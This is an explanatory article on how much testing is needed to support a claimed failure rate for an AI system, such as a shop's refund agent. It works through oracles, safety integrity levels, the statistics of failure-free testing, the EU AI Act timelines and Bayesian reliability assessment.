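# How much testing is enough to show that an AI system behaves correctly

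## What a test can and cannot show

Testing a computer system means running it on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Developers test a system before they release it, buyers test before they rely on it, and outside evaluators test on behalf of everyone else. Testing matters more for artificial intelligence (AI) systems than for most machines, because developers usually cannot predict an AI system's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Testers must decide when to stop, since stopping too early can lead to the release of a bad system and stopping too late wastes months. Software engineers have argued about when to stop since at least the 1960s, mostly with regard to programs that people wrote line by line. Many AI systems are instead learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include image classifiers, which label photographs, and large language models,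 which chatbots use.

Suppose an online shop hands its refund requests to an AI agent running on a language model. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to staff. Shop policy allows a refund on unused goods within 30 days of delivery. The owner has a few weeks and a modest budget to find out whether the agent behaves correctly before switching it on.

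### Failures, faults and oracles

Suppose the agent refuses a refund to a customer who was entitled to one. That is a failure, an occasion on which a system does something its claim says it should not do. A fault is the lasting defect that produces failures when certain inputs arrive. For example, the agent might count the 30-day refund limit from the order instead of the delivery. The fault is present on every request, but a customer who writes in the first week is within the limit on either count. If a parcel spends ten days in the post and the customer writes 25 days after it arrives, the agent counts 35 days and wrongly refuses the refund. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), call a fault dormant until it causes an error inside the system, and active once it does.

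Failures are events that a tester can count, but faults are harder to define. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) pointed out that in practice a programmer changes the program until the failing test passes and then identifies the fault by that change, though another programmer might have changed something else. They preferred to speak of a failure region, the set of failing inputs that a given change fixes.

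Seeing a system fail does not always show which part is at fault. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recounts that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software relabelled her repeatedly (vehicle, other, bicycle, unknown) and never determined where she was heading. The fault might lie in the classifiers that kept changing the label, in the scheme that preferred one sensor and then another, or in a tracker that could not follow an object when its label changed. Engineers could reasonably have started with any of them.

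A test also needs a way to decide whether each output is right, which testers call the test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. An oracle can be a rule, a person, a reference answer or another model. A few lines of code that compare two dates can check the 30-day limit, but the shop probably needs a person to judge whether a returned jacket looks unused. Barr and colleagues describe people as the final source of judgement where no automatic check is adequate. Oracles can also be wrong. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a failure from the judgement about it, because a reviewer can overlook a bad refund or mark down a good one.

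### Finding faults and measuring failure

Testing can find faults so that someone can remove them, or it can measure the failure rate, which is the probability of failure per unit of use (for the shop, per refund request). Tests that suit one purpose often suit the other badly. Frankl and colleagues call these two kinds of testing debug testing and operational testing. Zhao compares them to driving lessons and a driving examination. An instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres that the pupil does badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving.

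A tester looking for faults in the refund agent would write requests about split deliveries, gift cards and parcels that arrived on 29 February. If the agent fails on 20 out of 100 of these, the search has succeeded, but the result doesn't show what share of ordinary requests the agent fails on. To learn that, the tester has to sample requests in the proportions customers send them and wait for failures to appear.

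Counting faults does not give the failure rate either. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. So a team can repair bugs for months and barely reduce the failure rate.

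Frankl and colleagues compared mathematically how reliable a program becomes when testers hunt for faults and when they test on realistic inputs, assuming that programmers repair every failure they see. They found cases in which each method left the more reliable program. Hunting for faults does better when testers guess well where the faults are. When their guesses lead to failures that hardly ever occur in practice, the effort goes into repairs that nobody will notice, whereas testing on realistic inputs tends to find the most frequent failures first.

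### Dijkstra's remark

In a well-known line from *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

The argument behind it concerned a circuit at Dijkstra's university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds for each multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a negligible fraction of the pairs and may miss whole classes of awkward ones. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, cannot avoid this limit. Dijkstra's answer, described in the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, was to study a mechanism's internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work,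 "all others must work as well".

In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne notes an exception to the remark. If a function has only a small set of possible inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. Few systems that people worry about have so few inputs.

More important for the shop, the remark is about claims that allow no exceptions, such as "This agent has no faults." No sample of requests can establish that claim, but a sample can support the claim that the agent fails on fewer than one request in a hundred. If the agent did fail on one request in a hundred, 300 requests picked at random from real traffic would all pass only about one time in twenty. A clean run of 300 is therefore decent evidence that the true failure rate is lower, although it guarantees nothing about the next customer.

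A low failure rate is a weaker assurance than Dijkstra wanted. He insisted that every multiplication be right because nobody knows in advance which ones a program will need. A failure rate is an average, so it can be low even if the system always fails on some rare kind of request. For example, an agent that wrongly refuses every customer who writes in Welsh could easily pass the 300-request test if hardly any customers do.

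The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that, for a given failure rate, the outcome of one test does not influence or predict the outcome of another. If the 300 requests are one complaint about a late parcel, reworded 300 times, an agent that gets the first right will probably get the rest right too, and the shop will learn little more than it would from a single test. An agent that carries memory from one conversation to the next also breaks the assumption, since an early mistake can cause errors in later ones. Zhao warns that 2,000 linked responses can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones, and that an analyst who ignores the links will report more certainty than the evidence supports.

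### Test, diagnose, fix, retest

In ordinary software work, testing and fixing form a cycle. When a test fails, a programmer reproduces the failure, finds the code responsible, and changes it. The team then reruns the failed test and the tests that used to pass, because a fix can break something else. AI developers follow the same general cycle. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes testing, then fixes, then more testing before a company decides on a release.

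The cycle is efficient when the programmer can read the code. If the 30-day rule were an ordinary program, one failing test would lead the programmer to the line that used the order date instead of the delivery date. Changing that line would correct the handling of every late parcel in the failure region, including those no tester had thought of.

### When the behaviour is learned

An income tax calculator might leave the first 10,000 of income untaxed, tax income between 10,000 and 50,000 at 20 per cent, and tax anything above that at 40 per cent. A tester enters 30,000 and gets 4,000, which is correct. This result is good evidence about every other income in the middle band, because anyone who reads the program can see that the same lines handle them all. The tester adds an income from each of the other bands, then the values at the edges, where a programmer may have written "less than"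 instead of "at most". Fewer than ten tests can represent every income because someone has read the code and found no line that treats, say, 37,212 as a special case.

Now suppose the shop buys an image classifier that sorts photographs of returned goods into damaged and undamaged. A tester shows it a cracked mug, and it correctly answers "damaged". The tester still cannot tell how it will label the same mug photographed from the left or in evening light. The classifier is a neural network, a long calculation that depends on millions or even billions of numbers adjusted in training, so it has no line of code about mugs that the tester could read to find out. Every photograph goes through the same calculation, so the tester cannot group photographs by their path through the program, the way incomes were grouped into bands. People can group photographs by what they see in them, but the network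 may not treat all the photographs in a group alike. Zhao draws the same contrast between a calculator that ignores blank spaces in a sum, and so must give the same answer with or without them, and a classifier that may give different labels to two images a person cannot tell apart. Bloomfield and Rushby say people hope that a system that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones, and researchers have found many cases in which it does not.

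Learned systems also often lack a precise statement of what counts as a correct answer. Tax law determines the right answer for a tax calculator before the test begins. Nobody can write down what a cracked mug looks like in every possible photograph, which is a large part of the reason for training a network to recognize one. Bloomfield and Rushby say that for the perception software in driverless cars, there is typically no statement of what its picture of the surroundings should contain or how accurate it must be. Without such a statement, testers have less to check the output against. They often fall back on human labels or on a pseudo-oracle, which, as *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) explains, means running several systems built for the same purpose on the same inputs and comparing their answers.

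Written specifications are incomplete nearly everywhere, including those for programmed systems. The software engineer Mary Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a forty-year-old example of a computer that ran a chemical reactor. The requirement was to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if anything went wrong. The engineers meant the temperature and the pressure, but the programmers took it to mean settings such as the position of the catalyst valve. The computer had just opened that valve when something went wrong, so it left the valve open and the reactor overheated. But the programmers at least had a written requirement they could have discussed with the engineers, and a valve command they could correct once they understood the mistake.

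Frankl and colleagues based their analysis on programs that always give the same result for the same input, as an image classifier normally does. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the refund agent may pay a customer on one run and refuse the identical message on the next. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, contrast this with an online checkout, where the order either went through or did not. A single pass therefore does not show that the refund agent will handle even that same request correctly every time.

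Repairs also work differently, because a developer who discovers that the agent miscounts the 30 days may find no line of code to correct. Developers usually reword the agent's instructions or train the model further on examples of the right behaviour. Further training changes numbers that the model also uses for everything else. It may fix the errors on all late parcels or only on those that resemble the new examples, and it may cause errors on requests that the agent used to handle well. The repaired agent is a slightly different system from the one that passed the earlier tests, so those results may no longer hold.

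More testing of a learned system narrows the gap between what testers have seen and what the system will face, but does not close it. The evidence is a finite list of results, while the inputs still to come are practically endless, since customers will keep writing messages that nobody has written before. Testers need a reason to expect the results to hold for those messages. The tax calculator's readable code can provide one, but a learned system offers mainly a resemblance between old inputs and new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate how much such a reason matters. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the odds that it will run as long again are about even. If engineers already have strong grounds to believe that it contains no faults, the same clean run makes a further stretch ten times as long likely. Engineers may not have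 such grounds for a learned system. Random sampling from real use fills part of the gap, for as long as real use stays the same. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the particular settings in which the testers ran the model.

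## Stating the claim and the failure rate to be shown

The shop owner wants to know whether the refund agent is safe to switch on. "Safe" is too vague to test, so the owner has to replace it with a claim that a list of passes and failures could support or refute. The claim needs to specify what counts as a failure, the unit of use, the conditions of use, a maximum failure rate and a confidence level.

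Suppose the shop, an invented example throughout, receives 100,000 refund requests a month, and the owner most fears paying the wrong person. The claim might then be that, with 95 per cent confidence, the agent pays the wrong person on at most 1 in 10,000 written requests about orders from the shop's own website.

### The parts of the claim

The owner has to define "the wrong person" before testing starts. If a woman buys a coat for her grandson and he returns it, either of them might be the right person to pay. Once the shop has a rule, such as always refunding the card used for the purchase, a few lines of code can act as the oracle. An agent that refuses every request never pays the wrong person, so it would meet this claim. The owner therefore needs a separate claim about wrongful refusals, probably with a looser limit, since staff can correct a refusal when the customer complains.

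The unit of use is one refund request, however many messages the customer sends about it. If customers send five messages per request on average, counting failures per message would make the same agent's failure rate look five times lower.

Engineers call the conditions of use the operational design domain. For a driverless car, it might be certain roads in certain weather. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the example of keeping such cars to sunny, dry places, which makes dangerous situations rarer without changing the car. The shop's domain is written requests about its own orders, and staff still answer the telephone calls.

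A failure rate means little without these conditions. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a learned model as a sum over every input it could meet:

P(failure) = Σ fails(x) × P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x arrives, and fails(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Pai considers a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, so the only randomness is in which inputs arrive. For a language model that picks its words partly at random, fails(x) becomes the probability of failing on x. In both cases, if the shop starts selling in another country, the mix of requests changes, and the failure rate can change even though the agent is the same.

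Of the remaining two numbers, 1 in 10,000 is the highest failure rate the claim allows. The 95 per cent is the confidence level, which means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have passed the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the agent handles 95 per cent of requests correctly, or that there is a 95 per cent chance that the agent is good enough. A lower limit on failures or a higher confidence level would take more tests, and the claim as it stands already needs about 30,000 without a single failure.

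An agent exactly at the limit still pays the wrong person ten times a month on average, or 120 times a year. The owner cannot determine from statistics whether that is acceptable.

### An absolute limit or a comparison with people

The owner can judge a limit of ten wrong payments a month by comparing it with the number made by the staff who handle refunds now. If the staff make twenty a month, an agent at the limit would halve that number, and rejecting it for being imperfect would leave customers worse off. If they make two, the agent would make five times as many. The owner has to measure the staff's rate under the same conditions, which is hard because shops mostly learn of the mistakes that someone reports.

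People and software also fail in different patterns. Lohn points out that human operators differ from one another, which makes them less likely to all fail in the same way at once. Copies of one model share the same faults, so they can all fail together. Lohn adds that image classifiers already outperformed people on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but that critical industries have spent a century building systems that tolerate human error. Outperforming people at one task therefore does not show that a model can replace them in such a system.

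The choice of target has been most disputed for driverless cars. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, or about one in 4 million hours of driving at their assumed average speed of 25 miles an hour. A driverless car with one death per billion miles would be roughly ten times safer, but Herbert Diess, as head of Volkswagen, called a ratio of ten to one "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Diess thought that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

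On those numbers, the cars would prevent about 2,900 deaths a year, so some people would die who could have been saved if a stricter target delayed the cars. But Diess was probably right about the public. Bloomfield and Rushby describe wide acceptance of a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. They cite a San Francisco accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless car, which then dragged them for several yards. Cruise, the company running the driverless car, lost its licence to operate in the city, although its poor initial response probably contributed.

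Sometimes "as good as a person" means agreement with human judgements. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. On 191 questions, all eight versions chose the same topic and the human coders had chosen another. The versions split on a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble. The coders had filed it under law and crime, and three versions filed it under social welfare, which is a reasonable choice. If the shop counted every disagreement with a reviewer as a failure, it would count some of the reviewer's errors against the agent.

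### Targets in critical industries

Aviation uses an absolute limit. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the working life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a limit of about one failure in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness calculates the same figure differently. It starts with a limit of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, assumes a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divides that limit among them.

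The billion-hour figure therefore applies to one kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. This matters when comparing it with a target for cars. A car 1,000 times safer than human drivers would have one fatal accident from all causes in about 4 billion hours, which is far stricter than what aviation requires of all an aircraft's systems combined.

Other industries grade their failure limits by how much harm a failure could do. They call the grades safety integrity levels, or something similar, and Lohn tabulates several sets. Aviation's limits range from one failure in 1,000 hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. The car industry's strictest level is slightly looser than aviation's, and its lowest level starts at one failure in a million hours. Car engineers choose a level by considering how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation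 arises, and how easily a driver could regain control. An airbag that fires by itself falls in the highest level, and the loss of both rear lights falls in the lowest.

The general standard IEC 61508 also defines levels per use for equipment that operates only occasionally. The last column applies these levels to the shop's 100,000 requests.

| Safety integrity level | Highest failure rate per use | Failures a month at 100,000 uses |
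|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

The refund agent's limit matches level 4, the strictest level for systems used only occasionally. But the agent handles about 137 requests an hour, day and night, so at its limit it would fail about once every 73 hours, too often for even the loosest hourly level. A vendor could truthfully describe the agent either way, so a buyer who hears only "one in ten thousand" should ask how many times a day the agent is used.

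Lohn makes the same conversion for image classifiers. A classifier that reads ten images a second reads 36,000 an hour. To reach aviation's lowest level, one failure in 1,000 hours, it may get only one image in 36 million wrong, which is an accuracy of about 0.99999997. The lowest car level is 1,000 times stricter. When Lohn wrote, in 2020, the best classifiers were wrong on more than one ImageNet photograph in a hundred, even with five guesses at each. Blurring or darkening the photographs lowered accuracy further in Lohn's experiments. Lohn concluded that AI's reliability was a more immediate problem than testing it. The measured accuracies date from 2020, but the required accuracy applies to any classifier used in this way.

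Some safety engineers would object to giving software a failure rate at all. Lohn quotes an American military standard that describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine. In practice, aviation sets numerical limits for hardware, but for software it prescribes how rigorous the development must be. The objection is strongest where engineers can read the program and remove its faults one by one. They usually cannot do this with a learned system, and Pai expects aviation regulators to demand numerical targets for learned components as well.

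### From the system's limit to the model's accuracy

Lohn's calculation treats an error on any single image as a failure of the whole system. But a camera sees the same object in many successive images, and the system can combine them. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how much this matters for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign.

Pai starts from the harm a missed sign could cause. The pilots are already watching for signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, and aviation guidance allows one of those per 1,000 flight hours. Safety engineers divide that allowance among the parts of the system, and the sign detector's share comes to 2 missed signs in 10,000. The detector takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if its neural network spots one in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign only if the network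 fails on 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of 7 or more misses in 12 is about 1 in 20,000, which is well within the limit.

The network's target depends heavily on the assumption that it misses signs independently in each image. Successive images of one sign are nearly the same, and glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network either sees the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times its limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and uses the independence assumption only to set the network's target. Checking the finished system requires tests on realistic sequences of images. A tester who measured only the network's accuracy on single photographs could find that it met its target and still know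 little about how often pilots would go without a warning.

For the refund agent, the equivalent mistake would be to measure how often the language model misreads a name and report that as the rate of wrong payments. The claim covers the whole system, which may include other safeguards, such as a check that the refund goes to the original card.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them before selling them or putting them into service. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, and developers must reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no failure rate, confidence level or number of tests. Yorke compared British and EU documents and found that developers largely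 choose the measures and thresholds themselves, and for many high-risk uses also assess their own compliance.

British guidance is no stricter. Yorke cites a government testing framework that gives the example of a threshold of more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs being acceptable to reviewers. For the shop, that would allow nearly 20,000 unacceptable replies a month. Without a confidence level, the threshold is also easy to meet by luck, since five acceptable replies out of six would be enough.

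The words "prior defined" matter more, because a developer who can choose the conditions after seeing the results can improve almost any score. In Yorke's experiment, accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent when the analysis kept only the questions on which all eight versions agreed, although no answer had changed. If the refund agent fails on gift orders, the owner may remove gift orders from the claim only if staff handle them in real use.

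None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, so a refund agent probably falls outside them. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities. The new dates are not tied to the standards, so developers cannot count on another extension. A system on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities,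 whose developers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

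## How many tests a failure rate requires

The shop claims with 95 per cent confidence that its refund agent pays the wrong person on at most 1 request in 10,000. The number of tests needed to support this claim depends on how likely an agent with a higher failure rate would be to pass them by luck.

### A test with no failures

An agent that fails on a share p of requests gets through one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. An agent that fails on 1 request in 10,000 will pass 1,000 tests in a row about 90 per cent of the time, and 10,000 in a row about 37 per cent of the time, so the owner learns little from either result. The test has to be long enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent or, for any confidence level C, down to 1 − C:

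(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives the number of failure-free tests:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For the shop, C is 0.95 and p is 0.0001, so n is 29,956, or about 30,000. An agent with a higher failure rate would pass even less often, so any agent that breaks the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Equivalently, if n tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. That bound is about 1 in 100 after 300 tests without a failure, and about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000.

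A limit ten times stricter therefore needs ten times as many tests. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent adds far fewer, taking the total from 30,000 to about 46,000. The number of tests does not depend on the shop's traffic, so a shop with a million requests a month would need the same 30,000 tests for the same limit. It might want a stricter limit, though, because it could still be making 100 wrong payments a month.

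If a person needs two minutes to judge each result, 30,000 results take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The owner has only a few weeks, so a program will have to do most of the judging.

### Allowing for a failure or two

Suppose the agent pays the wrong person once in the 30,000 tests. An agent exactly at the limit would have one failure or none in 30,000 tests about 20 per cent of the time, so the owner can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence. But the evidence isn't worthless, and a longer test can allow for the failure. The general formula appears in a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*. It adds up the chances of no failures, one failure and so on up to k failures, and requires the total to be no more than 1 − C. For one allowed failure, the condition is:

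(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> + n × p × (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup> = 1 − C

The first term is the chance of no failures. The second is the chance of exactly one, which could occur in any of the n tests. The table gives the results for the shop's limit, along with the chance that two acceptable agents would pass each version of the test.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
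|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

An agent whose failure rate is half the limit fails the shortest test nearly four times out of five. A test's power is the chance that a good system passes it. The owner can increase the power by running more tests or by using an agent that is far better than the claim requires. A developer who wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 should probably aim for something like 1 in 100,000.

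The owner has to choose a row before testing starts. Someone who plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends testing to 47,400 tests gives a bad agent two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing above 5 per cent.

### Oracles that miss failures

These numbers hold only if the test oracle catches every failure. If it misses 20 per cent of them, an agent that pays the wrong person on 1 request in 10,000 will appear to do so on only 0.8 in 10,000. The owner then needs 30,000 / 0.8 = 37,500 tests without a recorded failure. An owner who stops at 30,000 has shown only that the true rate is below about 1 in 8,000. The owner can estimate the share of failures the oracle misses by adding known wrong payments to the results and counting how many the oracle flags.

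The correction depends on the 20 per cent figure, which may not hold for the mistakes this agent makes. Suppose the oracle checks that each refund went to the card used for the order the agent looked up. A customer writes about order 1043, the agent opens order 1034 by mistake, and the money goes to a stranger. The oracle approves the refund because the card matches the order. It will approve every mistake of this kind, so running more tests will not reveal them. The oracle has to identify the correct order some other way, for example from a list that staff prepared before the test.

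False alarms matter too when failures are rare. An oracle that wrongly flags 1 good payment in 1,000 will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests. Someone has to investigate each one, or the owner will reject a good agent.

### Repeated and linked tests

Suppose the 30,000 tests are 3,000 different requests, each run ten times. The repeats add some information because the agent's answers vary from run to run, but how much they add depends on how the failures are spread across the requests.

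Suppose the agent has trouble with 1 request in 5,000, pays the wrong person on half its attempts at those requests, and never does so on any other, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Ten attempts at a troublesome request will almost certainly include a failure, but a set of 3,000 requests has about a 55 per cent chance of containing no troublesome requests. An agent exactly at the limit would therefore pass more than half the time, instead of 5 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent with ten runs of each request, the owner would need 15,000 different requests, or 150,000 runs in total.

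If the agent always fails on 1 request in 10,000 and never on the others, all ten runs of a request give the same result. The 30,000 runs then count as only 3,000 tests and support a limit of 1 in 1,000. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 with ten runs each, the shop would need 30,000 different requests and 300,000 runs. Running 30,000 different requests once each supports the same limit, however the failures are spread. Repeated runs are useful when the owner wants to know how consistently the agent treats one customer.

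Test results can be correlated even when no input is repeated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects several reasons from earlier work. Inputs that cause failures often arrive close together, as when a driverless car meets a sudden change in weather and makes one mistake after another. A failure can also corrupt a program's internal state and make the next failure more likely, as can happen with an agent that carries memory between conversations.

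### One failure in a billion

This kind of testing is impractical for failure limits as strict as aviation's. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A computer that just meets this limit runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so a test of one copy would take more than a million years on average to reach the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Stopping at the first failure is the quickest way to measure a failure rate by waiting for failures, but a test that short has a high risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one.

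The strength of the evidence depends on the number of inputs tested, though, rather than the hours spent testing. Butler and Finelli work out how long the same requirement would take if each test needed only a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second in use would still need over a million years of testing, but one that receives an input once an hour would need about 32 years, and one that receives an input once a month would need 16 days. They did not think this helped much with the systems they cared about, because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, slower systems usually take longer over each input, and the tester also has to check every answer. The refund agent is closer to the cases where testing is quick, since the owner can run thousands of requests overnight on many copies, although checking the results may take longer than producing them.

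One way to try to reduce the number of tests is to test parts of the system separately and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong payment on 1 request in 1,000, and a separate check lets 1 wrong payment in 10 through. If the two fail independently, the system makes a wrong payment on only 1 request in 10,000. The owner could support the first rate with 3,000 tests without a failure and the second with about 30, roughly a tenth of the 30,000 needed to test the whole system directly.

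The argument for testing redundant parts separately assumes that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program to the same specification, then ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that two parts rarely fail together, a tester has to look for joint failures directly, which takes as many tests as the owner was trying to avoid. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept weaker requirements or stop trying to confirm the strict ones by experiment, and they found neither option appealing.

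### Even odds

The same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, looked at what a clean record says about the future. If a system has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, they put the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing at:

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

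When t equals t<sub>0</sub>, the chance is one half, which is the even-odds rule that Bloomfield and Rushby repeat. An engineer with no other knowledge would need a billion hours of testing without failure to expect even odds of another billion hours without failure.

The formula works for requests as well as hours. After 30,000 clean tests, the agent has a chance of 30,000 / 130,000, or about 23 per cent, of getting through its first month of 100,000 requests without paying the wrong person. This low chance is consistent with passing the test at 95 per cent confidence. The test made a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 unlikely, but even a rate of 1 in 50,000 means two wrong payments a month on average.

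To derive this formula, Littlewood and Strigini represented complete ignorance by treating all failure rates as equally likely before the test. They admitted that this is rather unrealistic, since few people believe a finished product is as likely to fail every minute as once a year. So they also considered a more knowledgeable observer, who wants a 50 per cent chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only a thousand. In one version of the example, the observer had to believe before the test that the chance was already 45.8 per cent. A thousand hours without a failure raised it only to 50 per cent, so almost all the confidence came from outside the test.

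### Miles to match a human driver

Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With p set to that rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, had driven just over 20 million miles by 2020 and has driven many more since.

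Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below a limit. Estimating the rate itself takes more driving, because the precision of an estimate depends on how many failures testers have seen. With x failures, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of x, as a share of the estimate, so a margin of 20 per cent requires (1.96 / 0.2)<sup>2</sup>, or about 96, failures. At the rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. For the refund agent, the same precision would take 96 wrong payments. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 960,000 requests, more than nine months of the shop's traffic.

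Comparing two similar rates takes even more testing. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20 per cent safer than people, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of showing it at 95 per cent confidence. An 80 per cent chance would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars were only 5 per cent safer. These figures are optimistic because the calculation uses a fixed, exactly known human rate, although the rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

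More common outcomes are much easier to test for. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it was no worse with 3.9 million injury-free miles, about two months of driving. Kalra and Paddock argued that developers would have to add other evidence to road testing, such as simulations and tests of chosen scenarios, because road testing alone could not settle the question of deaths before release.

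### Counting what engineers already know

The failure-free formula uses only the test results, so a car with a carefully checked emergency brake needs as many test miles as a car without one. Bayesian statistics can include the other evidence. An analyst uses that evidence to set a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. The test results then raise the probability of the failure rates that make those results likely and lower the probability of the others. Unlike in the failure-free formula, "95 per cent confidence" here means a 95 per cent probability, in the analyst's judgement, that the failure rate is below the limit.

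The weakness of the Bayesian approach is the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that few engineers can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. Analysts often choose a curve that is easy to calculate with, even though it implies beliefs that nobody holds. This hardly matters when testing finds many failures, because the results outweigh the prior, but when it finds none, the choice of curve can determine the conclusion.

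Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the engineer than a full prior. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the engineer states two beliefs. The first is the probability θ that the system's failure rate meets a goal ε, which is set well below the limit. The second is a lower bound on the failure rate, which no real car could go below because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many priors fit these two beliefs, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the system after the test.

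For a clean run, this least favourable prior puts all its weight on two failure rates. The share θ sits exactly at the goal, because a system that only just meets the goal is the least likely of the good ones to produce a clean run. The rest sits just above the limit, because such a system is the hardest of the bad ones to tell from a good one. The probability that the system meets the limit p, after n tests without failure, is then:

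θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

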